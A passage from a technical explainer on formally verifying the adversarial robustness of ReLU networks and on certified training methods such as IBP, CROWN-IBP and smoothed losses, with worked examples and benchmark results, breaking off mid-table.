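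The bound is easy to tighten at the last layer. Suppose the rival class's score is the output of a neuron that ranges from 0 to 2, and the correct class's score is the same output plus 1. The margin is always 1, but bounding the two scores separately gives a lower limit of 1 − 2 = −1. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer's weights and bound the margin directly. The neuron's output then cancels out, which gives a lower limit of exactly 1.

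### Straight lines around an unstable ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence on the inputs. Stable ReLUs cause no difficulty, since each one either passes its input through or outputs zero. For an unstable ReLU whose input h lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. The upper one joins the graph's two end points. CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and its successors simplify the triangle to one line above the graph and one below. The lower bound is a ≥ s·h, which is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1.

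A CROWN-type verifier starts from the margin and works backwards:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative.
3. It substitutes the formula for each h in terms of the previous layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear lower bound on the margin, Σ c_i x_i + d, that holds throughout the ball. To find its minimum, the verifier evaluates the bound at the original input and subtracts ε Σ |c_i|.

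In the tiny network, only the second ReLU is unstable. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, its upper line is 0.75·h2 + 0.15. The margin subtracts this ReLU, so the upper line is the one that matters:

z ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75(x1 − x2) − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.35.

At the original input, the right-hand side is 0.5. Moving within the ball can lower it by at most 0.2 × (0.25 + 1.75) = 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1. This proof of robustness succeeds where IBP failed because most of the effect of x1 on the two neurons cancels out.

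The bound is still 0.1 below the true minimum, entirely because of the upper line. At (0.4, 0.2), the second ReLU outputs 0.2, but the line gives 0.3. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at h = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|), or 0.15 here. The approximation is therefore least precise for neurons whose input can go far to both sides of zero.

The verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. Interval arithmetic gives them exactly in the first layer. In later layers they are estimates, and if they are too wide, the triangles are larger and a stable ReLU can look unstable. A later version, α-CROWN, recovers some precision by adjusting the slopes s with gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible.

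### Branch and bound

If the lower limit is still negative, a verifier can split the problem into cases. On the tiny network it would split on the sign of h2, as in the proof by hand. Where h2 ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.2. Where h2 ≤ 0, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.2, which is at least 0.4 anywhere in the ball. The smaller of these limits, 0.2, is the exact minimum.

The second limit is lower than necessary because it ignores the condition that defines the branch, x1 ≤ x2. β-CROWN uses such conditions through a Lagrange multiplier, β. In this branch x1 − x2 is never positive, so adding β(x1 − x2) to the margin, for any β ≥ 0, never raises it, and the sum is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the sum is 2·x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.6, the exact minimum for this branch.

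In a larger network, the procedure is a loop:

```
to do = [the whole ball, with no ReLU fixed]
while anything is left to do:
    take one subproblem and compute its lower limit on the margin
    if the limit is positive: this part is proved
    else if an attack finds an input with a negative margin:
        stop: the network is not robust here
    else: choose an unstable ReLU and add two subproblems,
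          one with h ≥ 0 and one with h ≤ 0
the network is robust here
```

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the margin is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds its exact minimum, so the loop eventually ends.

Researchers can also pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable ReLU then needs a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

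a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u·b and a ≤ h − l(1 − b).

The output must be zero when b = 0 and equal h when b = 1. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the switches, so it also uses branch and bound.

### Logic puzzles inside a network

The NP-hardness part of Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result holds because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "A or not B or C".

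The network that encodes a puzzle has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. The neuron ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other true/false assignment. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, one per clause, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output is used to rule these out. It sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

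NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and many real networks are easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on a benchmark that encodes random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables in this way. Four competing verifiers solved all 100 puzzles.

How hard an image classifier is to verify in practice depends on how many splits the proof needs, which depends on how many of the ReLUs are unstable. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all of them unstable.

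### Verifiers on PGD-trained networks

Xiao and colleagues tested a small MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.1. It had two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, with about 4,800 ReLUs in total. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it classified 95.04% of the test images correctly.

They then ran a complete verifier, based on the switch formulation above, for up to an hour on each of the first 100 test images. It proved the network robust on 19 images and not robust on four, and ran out of time on the other 77. On average, 1,518 of the network's ReLUs, almost a third, were unstable for each image.

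Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, but researchers now test them on larger networks and harder images. De Palma trained seven-layer convolutional networks with 10-step PGD and verified them by branch and bound, with bounds based on α-CROWN and β-CROWN and a limit of 600 seconds per image:

| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
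|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

De Palma stopped at 500 images because of the computing time. At 600 seconds per image, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could take 69 days on one machine.

Only the certified column uses the 500-image subset, so the gap between the last two columns is approximate. The choice of images can noticeably affect certified accuracy. One of the same paper's networks trained for provability had a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 TinyImageNet images, while such networks averaged 27.6% on the full test set. On ImageNet64 the corresponding figures were 5.6% and 14.1%. The choice of images could therefore shift the TinyImageNet result by several points, but it cannot explain the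 drop from 73% to 1% on CIFAR-10.

The TinyImageNet figure also shows that PGD-trained networks can sometimes be verified, although Mao and colleagues found no proofs in their ten-image test on this dataset. The radius of 1/255 probably helps, since a smaller ball leaves fewer neurons unstable, but ImageNet64 had no proofs at the same radius.

### Unstable neurons, dense weights and loose bounds

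Under IBP, a neuron counts as unstable when the half-width of its interval exceeds the midpoint's distance from zero. In the first layer, the half-width is the radius ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights, so it grows with ε, the number of inputs and the size of the weights. A large network can have many unstable neurons even if the proportion is small. Gowal and colleagues describe a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 hidden neurons. If only 1% were unstable, a verifier would still have 2,300 to consider.

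PGD training doesn't directly prevent this. The adversarial loss depends only on the margins at one input per image, so neurons can change sign elsewhere in the ball without increasing the loss. The loss also doesn't measure how tightly a verifier could bound the margins.

Adversarial training tends to push many weights to zero, which helps verification. In a linear network, larger weights let an attack do more damage, so adversarial training works like an ℓ1 penalty, a standard regulariser on the sum of the absolute weights. Xiao and colleagues saw the same tendency in deeper PGD-trained networks, but it was too weak to make verification fast.

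Adding an explicit ℓ1 penalty to the MNIST network's training reduced the average number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505. The verifier then proved 82.17% of images robust, with a limit of only two minutes per image.

They then trained a network with the same penalty and set every weight below 0.001 to zero. The average number of unstable ReLUs barely changed, at 503, but the average solving time fell from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds and the proved share rose to 89.13%. Dense weights slow verification even when the number of unstable ReLUs stays the same, because they add variables to the solver's equations.

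De Palma's networks were also trained with an ℓ1 penalty to encourage sparsity, but they were still almost impossible to certify on CIFAR-10.

Depth adds to the difficulty because each layer inherits the errors of the one before. Xiao and colleagues measured this on a sparse version of their MNIST network by comparing how many ReLUs interval bounds marked as unstable with how many the complete verifier did:

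| Hidden layer | Unstable by interval bounds | Unstable by the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Second | 188.4 | 185.3 |
| Third | 70.0 | 31.7 |

By the third layer, interval bounds more than doubled the count. Linear relaxations are tighter, but their errors also build up with depth, so branch and bound has to split more often before the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

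### What a timeout leaves undecided

A low certified accuracy may reflect either vulnerability or slow verification. For the original PGD-trained MNIST network, the true robust accuracy on the 100 tested images lies between 19% and 96%. The ℓ1 penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 19% to 82.17%, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 95.04% to 95.25%, so the original network was probably much more robust than the proofs showed.

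A third network from the same paper supports this. Its training also penalised unstable ReLUs, and the verifier decided almost every image. The true robust accuracy was between 94.33% and 94.38%, less than one percentage point below the 95.13% estimated using PGD.

Still, an image on which the verifier times out may not be robust. At ε = 0.3, a sparse MNIST network was 91.64% accurate under PGD. The verifier proved 77.99% of images robust, and the adversarial examples it found showed that the true robust accuracy was at most 83.83%. PGD therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 7.8 points.

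For roughly 70% of images, AutoAttack finds no adversarial example against the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and the verifier cannot prove that none exists. Most of these images may well be robust, since AutoAttack is much stronger than a single PGD run, but nobody has shown that they are.

### How large a network can be

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the broadest comparison of what verifiers can handle. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of similar cost, usually with a total limit of about six hours per benchmark. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 cases. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won and decided 3,164 of them. Vibecheck, a new tool written in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

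These totals include many small control networks and say little about image classifiers. The next table lists some of the benchmarks that are more relevant here, with the number of cases that α,β-CROWN decided either way:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
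| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it has only 18 cases, and some of them change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input region instead of splitting ReLUs.

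How a network was trained matters more than its size. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's networks were trained using CROWN bounds, and α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the benchmark's cases. The vision transformers have less than a thirtieth as many weights but were trained mainly with PGD, and the same tool decided only 62% of their cases, at the small radius of 1/255. Part of the difference may come from their architecture, since attention contains operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Both benchmarks also exclude images that a basic CROWN-type method could already verify, so the percentages describe harder cases than average.

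Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, which would be a large advance if they are correct. The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's builders had already removed most images with known adversarial examples. ACT returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and even α,β-CROWN returned one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Certified accuracy is therefore reliable only if the verification software is, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

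Small PGD-trained networks can be easy to verify. The sentence classifiers were also trained with a form of PGD, but they had only 128 ReLUs each, and two tools decided all 1,080 cases within a limit of 20 seconds per case. The tools proved 418 cases and found counterexamples for the other 662, so training against attacks had often failed.

None of the benchmarks resembles the leading networks on RobustBench, which combine PGD training with tens or hundreds of millions of weights and must withstand changes to every pixel. Even networks trained partly on IBP bounds can take too long to verify. One benchmark draws on six such networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, on which α,β-CROWN timed out for 2,994 of 60,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

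These timeouts can affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, compared with 60.28% for a wider version. But the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. If all those images were robust, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

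## Training directly on the verifier's bounds

PGD training does not take the verifier into account. The most direct remedy is to drop the attack and minimise the verified loss, L_ver. The verifier then runs on every training image, and backpropagation through its arithmetic computes how each weight affects the guaranteed bounds.

### From limits on the margins to a loss

If m_k is the verifier's lower limit on the margin over rival class k, the verified loss is

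L_ver = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_k)).

Wong and Kolter identified two properties of the loss that make L_ver an upper bound on L*. Adding the same number to every score must leave the loss unchanged, so that it depends only on the margins, and the loss must never fall when a margin falls. No input in the ball can then have a loss above L_ver, because its margins are at least m_k. Cross-entropy has both properties, but squared error between the scores and fixed targets lacks the first.

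With several rivals, L_ver can exceed L* even if every limit is exact, because each limit may be reached at a different input. Suppose there are two rivals, with margins 1 + x and 1 − x, where x is between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the verified loss is ln 3, or 1.099. But no x makes both margins 0, so the true worst-case loss is lower, at 0.759.

The tiny network has one rival class, so its verified loss of 0.798 exceeds its worst-case loss of 0.598 only because the IBP bound is loose.

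### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

Wong and Kolter used a tighter bound, based on the triangle around each unstable ReLU. Finding the smallest margin that the triangles allow is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Solving one for every image and rival class would take far too long, so they used duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

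They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The pass starts from the margin and multiplies by each layer's transposed weights. It sets the value to zero at an inactive ReLU, leaves it unchanged at an active one, and multiplies it by u/(u − l) at an unstable one. Using this factor is equivalent to drawing the lower line parallel to the upper one.

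On the tiny network, the margin has coefficients 1 and −1 on the two ReLUs. The second ReLU is unstable with u/(u − l) = 0.75, so the coefficients become 1 and −0.75. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives 0.25 for x1 and 1.75 for x2, the same linear bound as in the previous section. The margin is at least 0.1, so the verified loss is 0.644.

The backward pass takes little time, but computing the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons takes a forward pass for every input coordinate and another for every unstable ReLU. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, which Wong and Kolter estimated was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

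Training at ε = 0.1 reduced standard accuracy on MNIST only from 98.93% to 98.20%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, training at the same radius reduced it from 90.64% to 78.27%, and certified accuracy was 65.47%.

### Training with intervals

Mirman and colleagues had already trained networks on interval bounds. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues made the approach work much better by applying cross-entropy to the bounds, merging the last layer into the margin, and introducing a training schedule. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bound propagation (IBP), 8.5 with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with a sped-up version of Wong and Kolter's method.

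The schedule is essential because IBP's bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network. The loss at each step is

κ · L(x, y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver(x, y; ε).

Training begins as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then ε rises steadily to its target while κ falls to 0.5 or 0. On CIFAR-10, this transition took 50,000 of the 100,000 training steps. The final ε was 10% larger than the radius used for testing, because a larger training radius improved generalisation.

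Without the gradual increase in ε, no MNIST network at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of test images that show a "one", so the networks had probably learned to give every image the same label.

With the schedule, training changes the network until the normally loose bounds become fairly tight on it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of images, and an exact solver raised this only to 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

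The tiny network shows how this can happen and the drawback it can have. As before, there is a weight w in front of the second ReLU. IBP's lower limit is then 0.4 − 0.6w, while the true minimum is 0.4 − 0.2w, so reducing w raises the limit and narrows the gap. If the training data also contain the point (0.9, 0.05) from the other class, that point needs a negative margin.

| w | IBP lower limit | True minimum | Verified loss | Margin at (0.9, 0.05) |
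|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.798 | −0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.693 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.75 |

The network already misclassifies the second point by the time IBP can almost prove the first robust. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the network has lost its second neuron and can only separate the classes with a straight line. A real network has many other weights to adjust, but IBP training still pushes it to give up flexibility for tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues found very sparse filters in their trained networks and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

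### CROWN-IBP

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which combines the two kinds of bounds. It computes the limits of the hidden neurons with IBP, then runs a single CROWN-style backward pass from the margins. This avoids the computationally intensive part of Wong and Kolter's method. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary forward pass per class, and a later technique, loss fusion, removed the dependence on the number of classes.

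The training loss uses a weighted average of the two limits:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP.

An average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the loss remains an upper bound on L*. Usually β starts at 1 and falls to 0 as ε grows, so training uses tight bounds at the start, when it is unstable, and plain IBP at the end. On the tiny network the two limits are −0.2 and 0.1. Halfway through the transition their average is −0.05, and the verified loss is 0.718.

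CROWN-IBP certified 33.06% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a standard accuracy of 45.98%. Keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training raised standard accuracy to 54.53% and lowered certified accuracy to 30.45%.

At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 and certified 53.97% of images, against 44.81% for their best IBP network. Part of this difference comes from the final check, which used the tighter bound for the first network and IBP for the second. A fairer comparison is probably the 50.02% that the exact solver certified for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network.

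Bounds that are tighter than IBP's on ordinary networks can be much looser on IBP-trained ones. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3, and IBP certified 89.32% of the test images, while CROWN certified only 34.74% and Wong and Kolter's bound only 2.23%. The latter two methods can bound a ReLU from below with a sloping line, which drops below zero when the input is negative, even though the ReLU's output is never negative. IBP's lower bound on that output stays at or above zero. A network trained on one verifier's bounds may therefore be hard for other verifiers to certify.

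### Initialisation and two regularisers

These schedules were long. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 passes through CIFAR-10, as did Zhang and colleagues. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for long schedules to two problems and reduced the number of passes to 160.

The first problem is that interval widths explode in an untrained network. A neuron's interval is as wide as the sum of its n input intervals, each multiplied by the size of its weight, and a ReLU then halves the width on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the average width by

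(n/2) · E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose the starting weights, this factor is √n/4. For a layer with 32,768 inputs it is 45.25. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

The second problem is that IBP training favours inactive ReLUs. A ReLU that outputs zero throughout the ball has an interval of width zero, so making neurons inactive is an easy way to tighten the bounds. Too many inactive neurons leave the network unable to classify well. Adding batch normalisation to every layer helps, because it centres the neurons' inputs around zero before a learned shift and rescaling.

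Two regularisers then address the same problems during the period when ε is growing. The first penalises layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's:

L_tight = (1/τm) · Σ ReLU(τ − Δ_0/Δ_i).

Here Δ_i is the average interval width at hidden layer i, Δ_0 is the width at the input, m is the number of hidden layers, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. In the tiny network, the input intervals are 0.4 wide and the hidden ones 0.8, so the ratio of input width to hidden width is 0.5. With τ = 0.8, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.375.

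The second regulariser balances active and inactive neurons:

L_relu = (1/τm) · Σ [ ReLU(τ − min(p_i, 1/p_i)) + ReLU(τ − min(q_i, 1/q_i)) ].

The ratio p_i is the sum of the interval midpoints of the active neurons in layer i divided by the negated sum for the inactive ones. The ratio q_i compares their contributions to the layer's variance in the same way. Both ratios equal 1 in a balanced layer. If the active midpoints add up to 6 and the inactive ones to −2, then p_i = 3 and the smaller of p_i and 1/p_i is 1/3, which is penalised if τ is greater than 1/3.

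The full loss is L_ver + λ(L_tight + L_relu), where λ shrinks to zero as ε reaches its target. Training no longer transitions from the standard loss or from CROWN-IBP bounds.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave an average certified accuracy of 34.42% and a standard accuracy of 48.28%. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the 2,000-pass version of CROWN-IBP took about 58 processor-hours to reach a certified accuracy of 33.38%. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 15.86% to 17.64% with a tenth as many passes, but standard accuracy fell from 27.82% to 25.71%.

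Much of the improvement came from batch normalisation. In the 160-pass runs on CIFAR-10, it raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP from 30.57% to 32.99%, and the initialisation and regularisers together added another 1.43 points. Without the regularisers, the new initialisation slightly reduced certified accuracy. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues report that all state-of-the-art methods now use the regularisation of Shi and colleagues, including those that have since added attacks back to the loss.

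### The price in standard accuracy

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of similar sizes with each method, which gives a direct view of the cost:

| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy: ordinary training | PGD training | IBP training | Certified accuracy: IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.35% | 99.30% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.34% | 84.46% | 70.16% | 50.02% |
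| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.34% | 79.67% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 51.16% | 48.48% | 15.96% | 6.13% |

Training on IBP bounds reduces accuracy on unaltered images slightly on MNIST and severely on other datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassifies about half of the unaltered images. On ImageNet64, its accuracy on them is less than a third of an ordinarily trained network's.

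IBP training also sacrifices some empirical robustness. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the IBP network had an accuracy of 39.9%, compared with 47.04% for the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

The 8/255 result is one of the best-known early results for pure IBP training, but it also relied partly on adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that reaching it had required an extra PGD loss, which the original paper did not mention. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09%.

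Wong and Kolter's approach did worse at large radii. In the same comparison, its faster version had a standard accuracy of 28.97% and a certified accuracy of 20.79% at 8/255, although it matched IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255.

### Why the loosest bound trains best

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter bounds made worse training losses, even though they bring L_ver closer to L*. They trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3, and measured the tightness of each relaxation on an ordinarily trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

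| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitive to weights | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds only | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (same bound as Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% |

HBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps the exact dependence on the inputs for stable ones. IBP also gave the best result in four of five further comparisons on other networks and datasets. In the fifth, on a Fashion-MNIST network, the CROWN-IBP bounds were ahead by 0.7 points. The puzzle concerns training on a single relaxation throughout. The full CROWN-IBP method, which shifts from one bound to the other during training, often beats IBP.

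A tighter relaxation can do worse only because training fails to find its best network, not because of a limit on what the networks can represent. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies at least as many images on any given network, so its best possible network is at least as good, as Jovanović and colleagues prove.

IBP's looseness is not a fundamental barrier either, because Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with precise IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. How tight the bounds are depends on how the network computes the function. In the previous section, IBP gave loose bounds on the sum of 2 + x and 2 − x, but it gives an exact bound for a network that outputs the constant 4 directly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable network is small or that gradient descent will find it.

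Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss, the first of which is discontinuity. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses the lower line a ≥ 0 if |l| ≥ u, and a ≥ h otherwise. For example, the output might be ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a trainable weight w. When w is just below zero, CROWN's lower limit is 1, which is exact. When w is just above zero, CROWN switches lines and the limit drops to about 0. The limit's slopes on the two sides are 0 and 1, so the gradient does not indicate the drop.

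The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in these weights. The tighter relaxations use the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights, and each further layer compounds such ratios. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons, a CROWN bound can, in the worst case, be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 18 million. Functions this complicated can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

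The table fits this explanation, but it cannot separate the causes because the five relaxations differ in several ways. In a more convincing experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, which keeps the bound continuous but makes it looser. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a negligible widening to 80.0% with a widening of 1, so tightness does help when the other properties stay the same.

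They then used a variable widening of at most 1, which made the bound tighter than the fixed version but added jumps. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps but 57.0% with the most, far below the accuracy with the looser but continuous bound. Discontinuity alone can therefore outweigh tightness, although it took many jumps to have a large effect. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations directly, but improving one property usually harmed another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

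Earlier explanations are narrower. Lee and colleagues' 2021 theoretical account assumes a continuous loss, so it cannot apply to hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear relaxations regularise too strongly. When they trained with the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, one layer's weights grew until ε reached about 0.2, then shrank as the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing.

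A complementary account concerns how IBP training changes the network. Yuhao Mao, who also led the CTBENCH study, and other researchers examined propagation tightness, the ratio of the width of an output's exact range to the width of the range IBP computes. In the tiny network, the margin runs from 0.2 to 1.0, a width of 0.8, while IBP gives −0.2 to 1.2, a width of 1.4, so the tightness is about 0.57. Reducing w to zero raises it to 1. According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Mao's team showed that IBP-based training increases propagation tightness and that other methods do not. This explains why IBP's initial looseness matters little by the end of training, but not why training on tighter bounds works badly.

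### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the obstacle, smoothing them out should make tight bounds usable. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this by replacing the loss at the current weights θ with its average over randomly shifted weights:

L_smooth(θ) = E[ L(θ + u) ], where u is Gaussian noise.

In the CROWN example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the drop at w = 0 into a steep slope. The averaged limit at that point is about 0.54, and its gradient is about −3.5, so gradient-based training can now detect the drop.

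The paper tests two algorithms. PGPE estimates the gradient by comparing loss values at different random shifts, so it works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. RGS uses the relaxation's own gradients and is much more efficient. However, gradients sampled on either side of a jump do not reflect the jump itself. In the example, averaging them gives 0.5 instead of −3.5, so a method that only averages gradients would smooth out kinks and local optima better than jumps.

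With tight relaxations, the two algorithms beat state-of-the-art methods in many settings when all methods trained the same network architecture. This supports the view that the tight bounds were hard to optimise rather than inherently unsuitable for training.

Smoothing has not displaced IBP, though. Melis and colleagues report that all the leading methods now combine IBP with adversarial training.

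## Penalties that make a PGD-trained network easier to verify

Training on verified bounds costs a lot of standard accuracy. A gentler approach keeps the PGD loss and adds a penalty on whatever slows the verifier down:

L = L_adv + ρ · R.

The weight ρ sets how much the penalty R counts toward the total loss. Unlike the verified loss, this total is not an upper bound on L*, so a low value does not guarantee that L* is low. Any proof has to come from a verifier that runs after training.

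### Smaller weights and fewer ReLUs

The simplest choice for R is the ℓ1 penalty, which does not depend on the perturbation ball. Adding it and removing very small weights raised the share of images proved robust from 19% to 89.13% for the MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues. That comparison probably understates the gain, because the verifier had far more time per image for the plain PGD network, though it tested that network on only 100 images instead of all 10,000.

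Sparsity had little effect on accuracy because the researchers had picked the largest ℓ1 weight that did not hurt it. Standard accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%, and accuracy under PGD rose slightly.

They also removed ReLUs that the network hardly needed. If a ReLU was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced it with zero, and if it was inactive on fewer than 10%, they let its input through unchanged. Either way, the verifier has one fewer neuron to split. The average number of unstable ReLUs fell from 503 to 278, and the proved share rose to 91.58%.

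### The ReLU stability penalty

Branching is the main source of delay, so it makes sense to penalise it directly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that, in the worst case, each ReLU that becomes stable halves the number of subproblems.

If l and u are a neuron's lower and upper limits, the product sign(u) · sign(l) is −1 for an unstable neuron and 1 for a stable one, so training could try to maximise its sum over all neurons. But the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so it gives no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function and minimised

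R = Σ −tanh(1 + u·l).

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A neuron whose limits are both far above zero or both far below it contributes nearly −1, and a very unstable one contributes nearly 1.

In the tiny network, h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and contributes −tanh(1.84) = −0.951 to the penalty. The unstable h2 lies between −0.2 and 0.6 and contributes −tanh(0.88) = −0.706. Raising both limits of h2 by 0.2 makes it stable and lowers its contribution to −0.762. Raising them further lowers it again, so the penalty keeps acting on neurons that are already stable.

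Because tanh flattens out, the penalty has almost no effect on the most unstable neurons. With limits of −3 and 3, its slope with respect to either limit is about one millionth. The penalty also depends on scale. Dividing the incoming weights of h2 by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged and the network just as hard to verify, but the contribution of h2 falls to −0.761, almost as low as if it were stable. An ℓ1 penalty discourages this rescaling because it raises the sum of the absolute weights around that neuron from 3 to 10.2.

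Training needs l and u at every step, so Xiao and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic. These limits are conservative, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU but also some stable ones. For their smaller networks, the team used a tighter version that skips ReLUs known to be active and cancels shared inputs, as in the sum of 2 + x and 2 − x. This version uses more memory, but with it the verifier certified 89.79% of MNIST images at ε = 0.2. With the plain limits it certified 85.54%, which was worse than the 86.45% without any stability penalty.

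The next table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. All of them also had PGD training, the ℓ1 penalty and both kinds of pruning. The verifier had a time limit of two minutes per image.

| Setting | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Unstable ReLUs | Average solving time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
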